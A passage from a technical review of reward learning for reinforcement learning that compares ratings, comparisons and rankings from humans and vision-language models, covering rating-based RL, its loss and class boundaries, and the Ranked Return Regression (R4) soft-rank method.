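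These rates depend on much more than the reward model. When the researchers kept the same reward model but trained the agent only on recordings of the task in question, success fell to 0% in five of the six conditions for rigid objects and to 10% in the sixth. They never trained a reward model to predict the drawn heights directly, and they don't report how far apart the annotators' scales were. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking loss can turn inconsistent human scores into a usable reward, but it can't show how much worse regression would have been.

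The annotators drew some of the curves after training had begun. Early agents often found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored as good, which the researchers call "delusions". An annotator then drew curves for some of those episodes, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the agent. They usually went through this cycle two or three times per task. Christiano and colleagues had also found that they needed to collect comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Rankings and scores both have this problem, because annotators can only label behaviour they have seen.

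In a separate experiment, an annotator corrected the reward model while the robot learned to insert a USB key into a computer. The experiment started with 100 human demonstrations, all with sketches. Within eight hours the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the annotator had added only about 65 sketches. The researchers repeated this three times.

Sketching works only for tasks in which people can reliably tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues point out that this excludes tasks where speed matters and repetitive tasks such as walking, in which the robot returns to nearly the same position with every step. A rating or comparison of a whole clip can still capture how well a robot walks.

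### Ratings and comparisons from the same simulated judge

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, in ten environments. Six environments involve simulated robots that run, hop or swim, three involve driving, and one has a robot arm push an object. As in Christiano and colleagues' ablation, the feedback came from the true reward, but Metz, Geiszl and colleagues converted the rewards into ratings from 1 to 10 and also tested the effect of mistakes in the feedback.

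They collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training. To produce ratings, they calculated each clip's discounted return and divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals. If returns ran from 0 to 100, a clip with a return of 42 would get a 5. To produce comparisons, they labeled the clip with the higher return as preferred and left out pairs whose returns were nearly equal. The reward model learned from ratings with a squared-error loss and from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained it once and kept it fixed while the agent learned.

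To simulate mistakes, they added random noise to each rating, with a standard deviation of β × 10 points, and kept the result between 1 and 10. They tested reward models with β at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the lowest level typically shifts a rating by about one point. For comparisons, they added noise in the same proportion to the two returns and preferred whichever was then higher. The noise therefore reverses close pairs much more often than clear ones. At the lowest level, if we ignore the limits on the noise, two clips whose returns differ by a tenth of the full range come out in the wrong order 24% of the time, while clips that differ by half the range almost never do.

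Yu and colleagues' workers scored identical clips within one point of each other 58% of the time. By a rough calculation, that puts real raters' inconsistency between the two lowest of these levels, at least for the short robot-arm clips in that study.

Neither ratings nor comparisons did better overall. With error-free labels, several kinds of feedback were competitive, and agents trained on some of them matched expert agents in three environments. In others, such as the Ant and Swimmer tasks, agents did much worse than with the true reward. Descriptions, a type of feedback that scores a group of similar states and actions instead of a clip, usually gave the best results. Metz and colleagues conclude that other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, which they say challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior. They report learning curves but no statistical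 test of ratings against comparisons.

Noise affected ratings and comparisons in similar ways. In the two tasks examined most closely, a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker, noise in either made the learned rewards noticeably less similar to the true ones, and it did so more than noise in descriptions. The agents often still performed surprisingly well. Moderate noise sometimes even helped, perhaps because it made the model less likely to learn tiny differences between clips.

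The difference was clearest with fewer labels. Comparisons still worked relatively well, while agents trained on ratings got noticeably worse. One would expect the reverse, because a rating carries more information than a comparison. The result does agree with what Christiano and colleagues found for robots with 700 labels. However, Metz and colleagues warn that they took the smaller sets of ratings from the full data set without recalculating the ten intervals, which may have put ratings at a disadvantage.

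The ten-point scale is one likely reason regression did reasonably well here after doing so badly in 2017. However much the true returns vary, the worst clip gets a 1 and the best gets a 10, so no clip can dominate the squared error as it could with raw totals. The large number of labels probably helped too.

The simulation favours ratings in several ways, because its artificial judge doesn't rate as people do. The judge's scale is set from clips of both good and bad agents, whereas a person who rates the first clumsy attempts has to guess how good later ones will be. Each point on the scale also represents exactly the same increase in return. Regression assumes this, which makes it risky with human ratings. The judge's standard doesn't drift or differ from one rater to the next.

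The simulation compares two clips by scoring each with some error and picking the higher score. Shah and colleagues concluded that people don't compare this way, and comparisons built from noisy scores can't reproduce the greater accuracy that direct human comparisons may have. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is based on simple assumptions and recommend fitting it to measurements of real people.

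The numbers used to code the ratings may also have affected the results. A model that fits ratings of 1 to 10 over 50 steps predicts a positive average reward, between 0.02 and 0.2 per step, which helps in tasks where a fall ends the episode. A model fitted to comparisons need not predict a positive average. The researchers subtracted the running average from the learned rewards in some tasks, which would have removed this difference, but used the rewards unchanged in others, including the hopping robot and the humanoid.

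They also found only a weak relationship between how closely a reward model resembled the true reward and how well the resulting agent performed. In the Ant task, the learned rewards were highly correlated with the true ones, but the agents did poorly. In the Humanoid task, the correlation was lower, yet some agents did almost as well as the experts. Judging each type of label only by how well it recovers the true reward could therefore lead researchers to choose the type that produces worse agents.

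A designer can also combine several kinds of feedback. When Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards from all six kinds, the agent matched the best single kind in the cheetah task but did no better than the average single kind in the walker task. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead treats ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stops as evidence about one hidden reward function. It estimates that function by Bayesian inference, so nobody has to set the weight of each kind of feedback by hand.

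### Rankings from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can replace both the human judge and the formula. It has no access to the true reward, so its judgements contain real mistakes. It can also order several images in a single request. RL-VLM-F, an earlier system, used such a model to pick the better of two images. Katkuri and colleagues report that this worked better in every task than asking the model for a score, which is some evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores for artificial judges too.

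Katkuri and colleagues' comparison of whole and split-up rankings, from August 2026, also included single pairs, so it can show whether longer rankings work better. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the simulated robot arm was learning to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. After a warm-up, the system sent the model four groups of images in each of 182 rounds. A group contained two, three, four or five images. The researchers used the Plackett–Luce loss for whole rankings and the Bradley–Terry loss for split ones, and repeated every version five times. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts at the end of training. The last row is the "Oracle" baseline, which doesn't rely on the model's judgements.

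| Labels | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, whole | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 4, whole | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 5, whole | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Single pairs, RL-VLM-F method | 92 | 39 | 28 |
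| Oracle | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Single pairs did best in the drawer task, whole rankings of five in the door task and split rankings of four in the button task. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the door task, for example, split rankings of five succeeded in every attempt in two runs and in 0%, 10% and 25% of attempts in the other three. Katkuri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between whole and split rankings of the same size after correcting for the number of tests. The button task with five images came closest to significance, with whole rankings succeeding in 26% of attempts and split ones in 7% (p = 0.045 before the correction and 0.405 after).

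More surprisingly, longer rankings had no clear advantage over single pairs. A ranking of five images contains ten comparisons, so reward models trained on these rankings learned from about 7,280 comparisons over a whole run, against 728 for those trained on single pairs. The extra comparisons may have been less reliable. The system picked images at random, so a group could contain several that looked almost the same, and the instructions required a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". The ten comparisons within a ranking also involve only five images, so they are less informative than ten separate pairs.

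The choice of images seems to have mattered more than the loss. In a smaller test on the drawer task, the system sent the model one group of three images per round, and the reward model learned from whole rankings. With random images, the first three runs succeeded 27% of the time on average. When the researchers chose images from different stages of the task, the average over the same three starting conditions rose to 93%.

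## Rating-based reinforcement learning: sorting clips into quality classes

Rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a rating as a class label instead of a quantity. A person watches one clip at a time and calls it "bad", "middle" or "good", for example, and the reward model learns to predict the person's label.

### From a predicted return to a label

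The reward model still predicts a reward for each state and action. The method uses these rewards to work out how likely each label is:

1. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, with later rewards discounted, to get its return.
2. Rescale the returns so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. Set boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put in it.
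4. Calculate the probability of each label from the position of the return relative to the boundaries.

Suppose the model predicts returns of −10, 0, 20, 40 and 50 for five clips. Rescaling turns these into 0, 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 and 1. If a person called two clips "bad", one "middle" and two "good", the first boundary is halfway between the second and third returns, at 1/3, and the second is halfway between the third and fourth, at 2/3. If a stricter person called four clips "bad" and one "good", the "bad" class would extend up to 11/12. White and colleagues set the boundaries this way because people differ in how often they use each label.

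The boundaries only have to put the same number of clips in each class as the person did. They would still be at 1/3 and 2/3 if the person had rated the clip with the lowest predicted return "middle". Training to reduce the loss would then have to move that clip into the right class.

For a clip with rescaled return $\tilde G$, the probability of class *i*, which lies between the boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, is

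$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde G-B_i)(\tilde G-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde G-B_j)(\tilde G-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between the class's two boundaries. The minus sign then makes the exponent positive, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant *k* sets how closely the person's ratings are assumed to follow the boundaries. The loss is the cross-entropy, the sum of −log *Q* over the labels the person gave.

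With boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and *k* = 30, the probabilities are:

| Rescaled return | "Bad" | "Middle" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1/6 | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.933 | 0.033 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.788 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

For a clip that the person rated "middle", the loss is 0.07 at a return of 0.5 and 0.24 at a return of 0.6, even though both returns are well inside the "middle" class. The loss therefore penalises variation inside the class, although the person never said that all "middle" clips were equally good. Kharyal and colleagues later used this property to prove that the loss can exclude the true reward function.

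### What the loss does with order

White and colleagues state that each label is most probable when the return is at the midpoint of its class. That is true of "middle" in the table, but "bad" is more probable at 0 than at its midpoint of 1/6. Multiplying out the exponent shows why:

$$-k(\tilde G-B_i)(\tilde G-B_{i+1}) = -k\tilde G^2 + k(B_i+B_{i+1})\tilde G - kB_iB_{i+1}$$

The squared term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the sum. For two neighbouring classes, what remains is

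$$\log\frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i} = k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)\,(\tilde G-B_{i+1})$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher label against the lower one. It rises linearly with the return and equals zero at the boundary between the two classes. An inner class has other classes on both sides, so its label is most probable near the middle of its range. The lowest class has other classes only above it, so its label becomes more probable as the return falls to 0. The loss therefore pushes the returns of clips in the lowest class towards 0 and those of clips in the highest class towards 1.

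The difference is larger when the classes are narrower. The paper illustrates the formula with five equal classes and *k* = 30, which give the lowest label a probability of 0.76 at the midpoint of its class and 0.92 at 0.

The straight line also means that the loss uses the order of the labels. If a person called a clip "bad", a predicted return of 0.5 gives a loss of 3.4 and a return of 0.9 gives a loss of 16, because 0.9 is two classes away instead of one. The loss of an ordinary classifier, which has a separate score for each label, does not treat "good" as a worse mistake than "middle". In this respect the method resembles Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinal regression for graded preferences, except that White and colleagues calculate the cut-offs from the number of clips in each class instead of learning them.

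A loss that uses the order of the classes can still space them equally. Suppose a very flexible reward model fits three classes perfectly. The loss pushes the "bad" clips to 0 and the "good" clips to 1, and the "middle" clips settle at 0.5 because each boundary lies halfway between neighbouring groups. A regression on ratings of 0, 1 and 2 assumes the same equal spacing. A real model won't get that far if similar states and actions occur in clips with different labels, but the loss still pushes it towards equal spacing, which the person never specified.

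If all clips have the same length, the learned reward has no natural zero, as with comparisons, because the rescaling removes any constant added to every reward. Even a set of clips that are all bad is stretched over the whole range from 0 to 1. Rating clips as bad therefore doesn't determine whether their rewards are negative. If episodes can end early, an agent trained on this reward may have the same trouble with loops and endings as VI-TAMER's agents.

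Finally, the number of classes changes how strict the loss is. With equal classes and *k* = 30, a clip in the centre of an inner class gets its own label with probability 0.93 if there are three classes, 0.62 if there are five and the clip is in the central one, and about 0.39 if there are eight. To keep the labels equally distinct, *k* would have to grow with the square of the number of classes.

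### How many classes work best?

White and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped. A program divided the largest possible range of returns into equal intervals and rated each clip by the interval that contained its true return. For the comparison method, the program picked the clip with the higher true return. Both methods received 1,000 labels for the Walker and 2,000 for the Quadruped, and the researchers repeated each version ten times. They trained several reward models and requested labels for the clips on which the models disagreed most.

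In the Walker task, performance improved with the number of classes, and ratings with five or six classes worked better than comparisons. In the Quadruped task, performance got worse with more classes, though ratings with two or three still worked better than comparisons. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the evenly spaced intervals, which may not have suited the clips the Quadruped produced.

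*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) uses the method as a baseline and reports the same pattern. Going from three classes to six raised the Walker's average score from 633 to 798 but lowered the Quadruped's from 454 to 200. So the best number of classes depends on the task, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

One of the paper's authors then rated clips of a simulated running Cheetah, using scales with two to eight classes. Over three runs per scale, agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues say performance dropped at eight because it is hard to give each class a clear meaning and use it consistently. If *k* stayed the same, the less distinct labels in the loss could also have contributed. A test with one expert rater and three runs per scale can't separate these explanations, and it is weak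 evidence about what scale other people should use.

### Twenty people, two labels

The main evidence from people is a study with 20 participants who had no experience with the simulations. Seven worked on the Cheetah, seven on a Swimmer and six on a one-legged Hopper that had to learn a backflip. Each person trained one agent with ratings and another with comparisons, in random order, spending 30 minutes on each with a ten-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds. After the person finished, the agent kept training until it reached four million steps.

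Participants could only choose between two labels, "good" and "bad". The study therefore didn't test whether people benefit from a finer scale, and a single rating could convey no more than one bit, the same as a preference. With two classes, the formula for *Q* reduces to

$$Q_{\text{good}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tilde G-B_1)}}$$

Apart from the factor *k*, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed threshold in place of the second clip. The study in effect compared asking people whether one clip is better than another with asking whether a clip is better than their own standard. Each class has only one neighbour, so the loss doesn't pull any clip towards a midpoint.

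Ratings did about as well as comparisons for the Cheetah and better for the Swimmer. One Cheetah agent trained with ratings finished below −10, when most of the others finished above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't understand the task. They also report results for the three best participants, where ratings were consistently ahead in both tasks. This is weaker evidence than the averages over all seven participants, because the three were chosen by their results. An author also trained agents both ways, and ratings did better in both tasks, but with only one run each.

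Nobody had a reward function for the backflip, so the researchers judged the best agents by watching videos of them. Both methods produced a backflip, but the researchers thought the one learned from ratings was closer to what they wanted.

### How long does a label take?

Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute, which is about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per preference. White and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier and more efficient than preferences. For the Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because many pairs of clips looked very similar.

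But each preference covers two clips, so people who compared clips got through 17.4 a minute. Ratings were therefore faster when counted by answers, but slower when counted by clips. For training a reward model, the information in the answers matters more than either count. If half the clips are good, a good-or-bad rating can convey a full bit, and ratings can provide much more information per minute than preferences. If only one clip in ten is good, as may happen early in training, a rating conveys at most 0.47 bits on average. Fourteen ratings then provide up to 6.6 bits, while the preferences made in the same time can provide 8.7, since either clip in a random pair is equally likely to win. Ratings lose their advantage once fewer than about 15% of clips are good (or fewer than about 15% are bad). This calculation ignores mistakes, which may be more common in one format than in the other.

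The speed of comparisons also varies between studies. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair, about as long as White and colleagues' participants took to rate a single clip. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, when each question appeared in only one pair, a comparison took about 10.5 seconds, whether people were judging the relevance of search results or distances between cities. Scoring relevance from 0 to 100 took about 9 seconds, but estimating a distance took 19. Scoring on a familiar scale can therefore be as fast as comparing, but estimating an unfamiliar quantity is much slower.

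Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 online workers to judge ten popular paintings in three ways. The workers rated each painting from one to five stars, scored it with any positive whole number, and chose one painting from each of the 45 possible pairs. Star ratings and comparisons were much quicker per question than number scores, which many workers found hard to keep consistent, but the 45 comparisons took the longest in total.

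The workers then saw the three rankings produced from their own answers, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, 243 workers preferred the ranking from comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers. However, the ranking from comparisons used more than four times as many answers, and when ten paintings are rated on a five-star scale, some are bound to get the same rating.

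A better interface can also make comparisons faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they compared groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Their error rate was also slightly lower, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%. If White and colleagues' participants had sped up by the same proportion, they would have given about 16 preferences a minute, more than the 14 ratings a minute they gave.

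### Workload and limits

In questionnaires, the 20 participants found comparisons more demanding than ratings and felt more insecure and discouraged when making them. When asked to compare the two methods directly, they gave similar answers and thought they had done the task more successfully with ratings. They liked both equally, though, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging. White and colleagues report medians and quartiles without a statistical test, and participants had only two labels to choose from when rating. Someone who has to decide between "quite good" and "good" hundreds of times may find rating harder.

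White and colleagues name several limits of their method. The classes can be very uneven in size, which makes the reward model harder to train. People may also rate inconsistently as they get tired or lose concentration. The method doesn't try to distinguish between clips with the same label, so the learned reward may be less refined than one learned from comparisons. The researchers suggest using ratings first, to learn quickly what is good and bad, and comparisons later, to learn finer differences.

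### Tuning the method

Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress. Using simulated ratings, they varied *k* from 0.1 to 10 for the Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, with two or six classes. With the original formula, *k* = 1 gave the highest average in four of the six cases, but some of the leads were tiny. For example, the Quadruped with six classes scored 478 with *k* = 1 and 474 with *k* = 5, each with an uncertainty of about 138.

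The objection to midpoints depends on *k*, because a low *k* makes the loss behave less like sorting clips into narrow classes. With three equal classes and *k* = 1, the probability of "middle" is about 0.358 at returns of both 0.5 and 0.6, so the loss barely penalizes variation within that class. The probability of "bad" falls from 0.43 at a return of 0 to 0.22 at a return of 1. Training therefore mostly lowers the predicted returns of "bad" clips and raises those of "good" clips, and it barely constrains "middle" clips.

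Rose and colleagues also propose a new formula for *Q* that uses the squared distance from the midpoint of each class:

$$Q_i \propto e^{-k\left(\tilde G-\frac{B_i+B_{i+1}}{2}\right)^2}$$

If all classes are equally wide, the new formula gives the same probabilities as the original, because the two exponents differ only by a constant. With unequal classes, it can put clips on the wrong side of a boundary. For example, if there are two classes with a boundary at 0.8, their midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so the higher label becomes more probable from 0.65 upwards, which is well inside the lower class.

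Ordinary choices in building and training the neural network also had large effects. For the Cheetah with two classes, replacing the reward model's Tanh function with ArcTan raised the score from 130 to almost 300. The strictness of the simulated rater, which the researchers varied by moving the thresholds between labels, had a large effect too. Most of these tests used only three to five runs per setting, and scores varied widely between tests. Walker agents with two classes averaged up to 923 in the tests of *k*, but no more than 614 in a test that randomly switched off parts of the network during training. Picking the best setting from each test therefore probably overstates the benefit of that setting.

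### Adding a regression, or steering the policy directly

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, bring regression back. They argue that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, so that it ignores the fact that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. That is true of an ordinary classifier but not of this loss, as its log-odds show. They add a squared-error loss that compares the clip's return, before rescaling, with a target:

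$$\log\left(1 + 0.5 \times \text{sum of the rating over all steps}\right)$$

For a clip of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. The gap between the targets for ratings 0 and 1 is therefore almost five times as large as the gap between those for 1 and 2. The researchers chose the logarithm to keep high ratings from dominating the training, not to reflect how people think of the ratings. The regression supplies the fixed scale and zero point that the rescaling removes, but the zero point comes from coding the worst rating as 0.

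The program learns how much weight to give each loss. In six simulated tasks with two to six classes, this learned combination did consistently better than the original method, though regression alone or a fixed equal weighting was slightly better in a few cases. The 2,000 ratings per run came from applying exact thresholds to the true reward rather than from people, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chosen targets suit human ratings.

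The multi-level method by Wu and colleagues uses the ratings a second time, to influence the policy itself. The agent still maximises the learned reward, but it also gets credit for behaving differently from clips outside the top class. To measure the difference, the researchers fit a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the clips in each class and another to the agent's current behaviour. They then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The worst class has a weight of 1, the next 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. (The printed update subtracts the divergence, which would pull the agent towards the bad clips. The description requires adding it.)

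This uses the absolute meaning of "bad", which the rescaled returns lose. The weights are guesses about how much worse each class is, much like the margins some developers add to graded preferences, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to choose them. An agent's behavior can also differ from the behavior in a bad clip without being better.

With simulated ratings, the addition improved the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. Both exceptions had three classes, and the researchers attribute them to the low classes being too broad. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but the Cheetah improved by 29% to 60%. The largest reported gain, 226% for the Quadruped with five classes, may come from a copying error, because the score of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the Walker's with four classes.

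### Ratings from a vision-language model

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used ratings from Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. Their method, ERL-VLM, asks the model to describe what an image or short clip shows about progress on the task, then to choose a label such as "bad", "average" or "good". They prefer ratings partly because a vision-language model often labels one clip as better when the two are of similar quality. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method based on comparisons, lets the model answer "unsure" and discards those pairs, whereas ERL-VLM can use every rating.

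The original training procedure was unstable with these ratings, partly because the classes were uneven. Early in training nearly all behaviour is bad, so a batch of randomly chosen clips may contain only "bad" ones. Because returns are rescaled within each batch, tiny differences between bad clips then fill the range from 0 to 1, and the batch has no examples to show where the other classes begin. The reward model tended to predict the most common label for every clip. Luu and colleagues fixed this by including clips from every class in each batch and giving more weight to the rare classes.

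The other problem was wrong labels. Cross-entropy can become very large when a label contradicts a confident prediction, so a few mistakes can have a large influence. Luu and colleagues replaced it with the mean absolute error, which for one clip is

$$\sum_i |\mu_i - Q_i| = 2\,(1-Q_{\text{label}})$$

where $\mu_i$ is 1 for the label given and 0 for the others. This can never exceed 2. It also reduces the influence of a clip in proportion to the probability of its label, so the model learns less from labels that it finds implausible. Their formula leaves out *k*, which amounts to setting it to 1, and the probabilities then never get close to zero. With three equal classes, a "bad" clip at the top of the range still has about half as much influence as one at the bottom. The protection against wrong labels is therefore weaker than it would be with a high *k*, yet the change of loss brought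 the largest improvement in their tests.

Luu and colleagues tested ERL-VLM on three simulated robot-arm tasks and four types of household task, such as picking up an object or cooling it in a fridge. Over three runs, it did better than every other method in six of the seven. RL-VLM-F did about as well at opening a drawer but almost completely failed in the household tasks, where the budget of 1,500 questions came to only 75 for each of 20 tasks. In two types of household task, ERL-VLM also did better than the environment's own reward, which gives the agent little guidance before it succeeds. On a real robot arm with 50 demonstrations per task, the learned reward led to a 60% success rate at opening a drawer, compared with 37% for a reward given only at the end and 23% for imitation.

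Differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding for RL-VLM-F, where comparisons worked better than asking the model for a score. ERL-VLM instead asked the model to choose between three described labels, and it also used a more robust loss and balanced batches. The experiments don't separate the benefit of ratings from the benefit of the changes to the loss and batches.

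With a vision-language model as the rater, two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which either happens or doesn't, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open. Four classes were worse in both tasks. Luu and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous and inconsistent ratings, and think that better descriptions of the labels might make finer scales useful.

Later systems train a vision-language model to give ratings. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), RoboReward predicts a progress score from 1 to 5 for a whole recording. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that, in tests on a real robot arm, the model's scores closed much of the gap to rewards given by a person and worked much better than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robots. A related system, Robometer, also trains its model on comparisons between recordings.

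## Ranked Return Regression: training on the order of the ratings

Rating-based reinforcement learning uses the order of the labels, but its loss also pushes clips with the same label towards similar predicted returns. In 2026, Kharyal and colleagues introduced Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), which avoids this with a loss that depends on how the predicted returns rank clips with different labels. They prove that this loss never rules out the person's true reward function if the ratings contain no mistakes.

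### From returns to ranks

To calculate the loss, the program does the following:

1. Draw one clip at random from each rating class.
2. Add up the predicted rewards over each clip, with later rewards discounted, to get its return.
3. Rank the clips by predicted return, from 0 for the lowest to *n* − 1 for the highest, where *n* is the number of classes.
4. Take the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

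With $\hat R_i$ for the rank of clip *i* and $c_i$ for its rating, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat R_i - c_i\right)^2$$

The paper gives an example with three clips rated 1, 2 and 0, which the model ranks 0, 2 and 1. The second clip is in the right place and the other two are each off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

Drawing one clip per class makes the ranks and the ratings comparable. If a draw contained one clip rated 0 and two rated 1, the ranks would be 0, 1 and 2, and even a perfect model would have some error. The procedure also gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. In the experiments, each update of the reward model used 64 draws, because a single draw can give a misleading gradient.

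Step 3 is a problem for gradient descent, which relies on how small changes in the predictions affect the loss. Raising a clip's predicted return from 4.0 to 4.1 usually leaves every rank, and so the loss, unchanged. Otherwise, two clips abruptly swap ranks. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the predictions. The method comes from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020).

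Three clips have six possible rankings, such as (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1), which form the corners of a flat hexagon when plotted in three dimensions. To compute the soft ranks, the method divides the predicted returns by a smoothing strength λ and finds the point in the hexagon closest to the result. If the returns are far apart, this point is a corner, and the soft ranks are the ordinary ranks. Returns that are close together give a point inside the hexagon, where the soft ranks are fractions.

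With two clips, the hexagon becomes a line segment and the formula is simple. If the returns differ by *d*, the soft ranks are

$$\frac12 - \frac{d}{2\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac12 + \frac{d}{2\lambda}$$

until *d* reaches λ, and from then on they are exactly 0 and 1.

### How large the gaps must be

Kharyal and colleagues set λ to 1 in their experiments. The table shows what this does with three clips rated 0, 1 and 2.

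| Predicted returns | Soft ranks | Loss | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.73, 0.93, 1.33 | 0.33 | Spreads all three returns out |
| 0, 0.5, 3 | 0.25, 0.75, 2 | 0.04 | Moves the first two apart |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | None |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2.67 | None |

(The paper illustrates soft ranks with 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 for returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The method can't produce these values, because soft ranks always have the same sum as ordinary ranks, which is 3 here.)

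In the first row, all the gaps are below 1, and each soft rank is the return plus a constant. The loss is then an ordinary regression on the ratings with a free zero point. It pushes neighbouring returns towards gaps of exactly 1, as if the steps between ratings were equal. Once a gap reaches 1, the loss stops acting on it, so the gap can grow to any size. R4 therefore becomes a pure ranking loss once the returns are far enough apart. The ranking loss that Cabi and colleagues used for reward sketching had a similar cut-off, at 0.1.

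In the simulated online experiments, Kharyal and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the predicted rewards. This penalty can also bring back equal steps, because it is lowest when the gaps are no larger than necessary and so favours gaps near 1 throughout.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of R4. The order is completely wrong, but the gradient is zero because the returns are so far apart that a small change wouldn't affect the ranks. The Bradley–Terry loss has its largest gradients on confident mistakes like this. With R4, a clip whose return is far above or below all the others gets no direct correction, although its return may still change when the model learns about similar behaviour in other clips. A new reward model usually predicts similar returns for every clip, so the gradient is normally nonzero when training starts. The weakness may also help when a rating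 is wrong, because a mistaken rating has no influence on a clip's return if the model confidently disagrees with it.

Before R4, Blondel and colleagues used the squared error between soft ranks and target ranks to predict rankings, because minimising it is equivalent to maximising Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. R4 adds a way to apply this error to ratings, where many clips share a value.

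Their experiment also included a comparison that the R4 paper lacks. They trained a simple linear model on 21 data sets, once with soft ranks and once by regressing its scores directly on the target ranks. Soft ranks worked better on 15 data sets, about equally well on four and worse on two. Where they helped, the rank correlation typically rose by 0.02 to 0.07, for example from 0.70 to 0.77 on housing data. This is fairly direct evidence that comparing ranks can work better than fitting numbers, but the targets were complete rankings, not human ratings.

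### Rating classes that change

The number of classes can change during training because the program ranks whatever classes exist at the time. If a person has used 0 as the lowest rating and then sees something worse, they can rate it −1. The program then ranks the larger set of classes from 0 to *n*, and nobody has to recode the earlier ratings. A regression would require someone to decide how far −1 is below 0.

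Kharyal and colleagues use this in their simulated experiments. Early in training nearly all behaviour is poor, and a fixed scale would put most of it into the lowest class. Their artificial rater therefore starts with narrow classes for low returns and merges them after the first 40 ratings. For a simulated walking robot, the scale begins with 16 classes, the lowest three covering returns of 0–10, 10–20 and 20–30. It ends with ten classes, with those three merged into one.

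Merging classes deliberately discards information. For example, a clip with a return of 25 no longer has to rank above one with a return of 5. This does little harm if the agent no longer behaves that badly, and the reward model doesn't have to learn distinctions that have stopped mattering. Adding a class at either end is also harmless, but adding one in the middle is riskier because some clips the person has already put in the neighbouring classes may belong in the new one.

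The researchers compare this flexibility to the way people adjust their standards over time, but merging or adding classes doesn't correct for drift. If a rater's standards have risen enough to reverse the order of two ratings, the loss will train the model on the wrong order unless the two classes happen to merge. The researchers' artificial rater changes how finely it divides the scale, but it never gives the worse of two clips the higher rating.

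### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The person has a fixed reward function and sorts the clips into classes by their returns, without mistakes.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent that function.
- The soft ranks are equal to the ordinary ranks.

According to the theorem, a reward function minimises the R4 loss exactly when it puts every pair of clips from different classes in the right order. The set of these functions is complete, because it includes every function that fits the ratings, and minimal, because it includes no others. The person's own reward function must be in the set.

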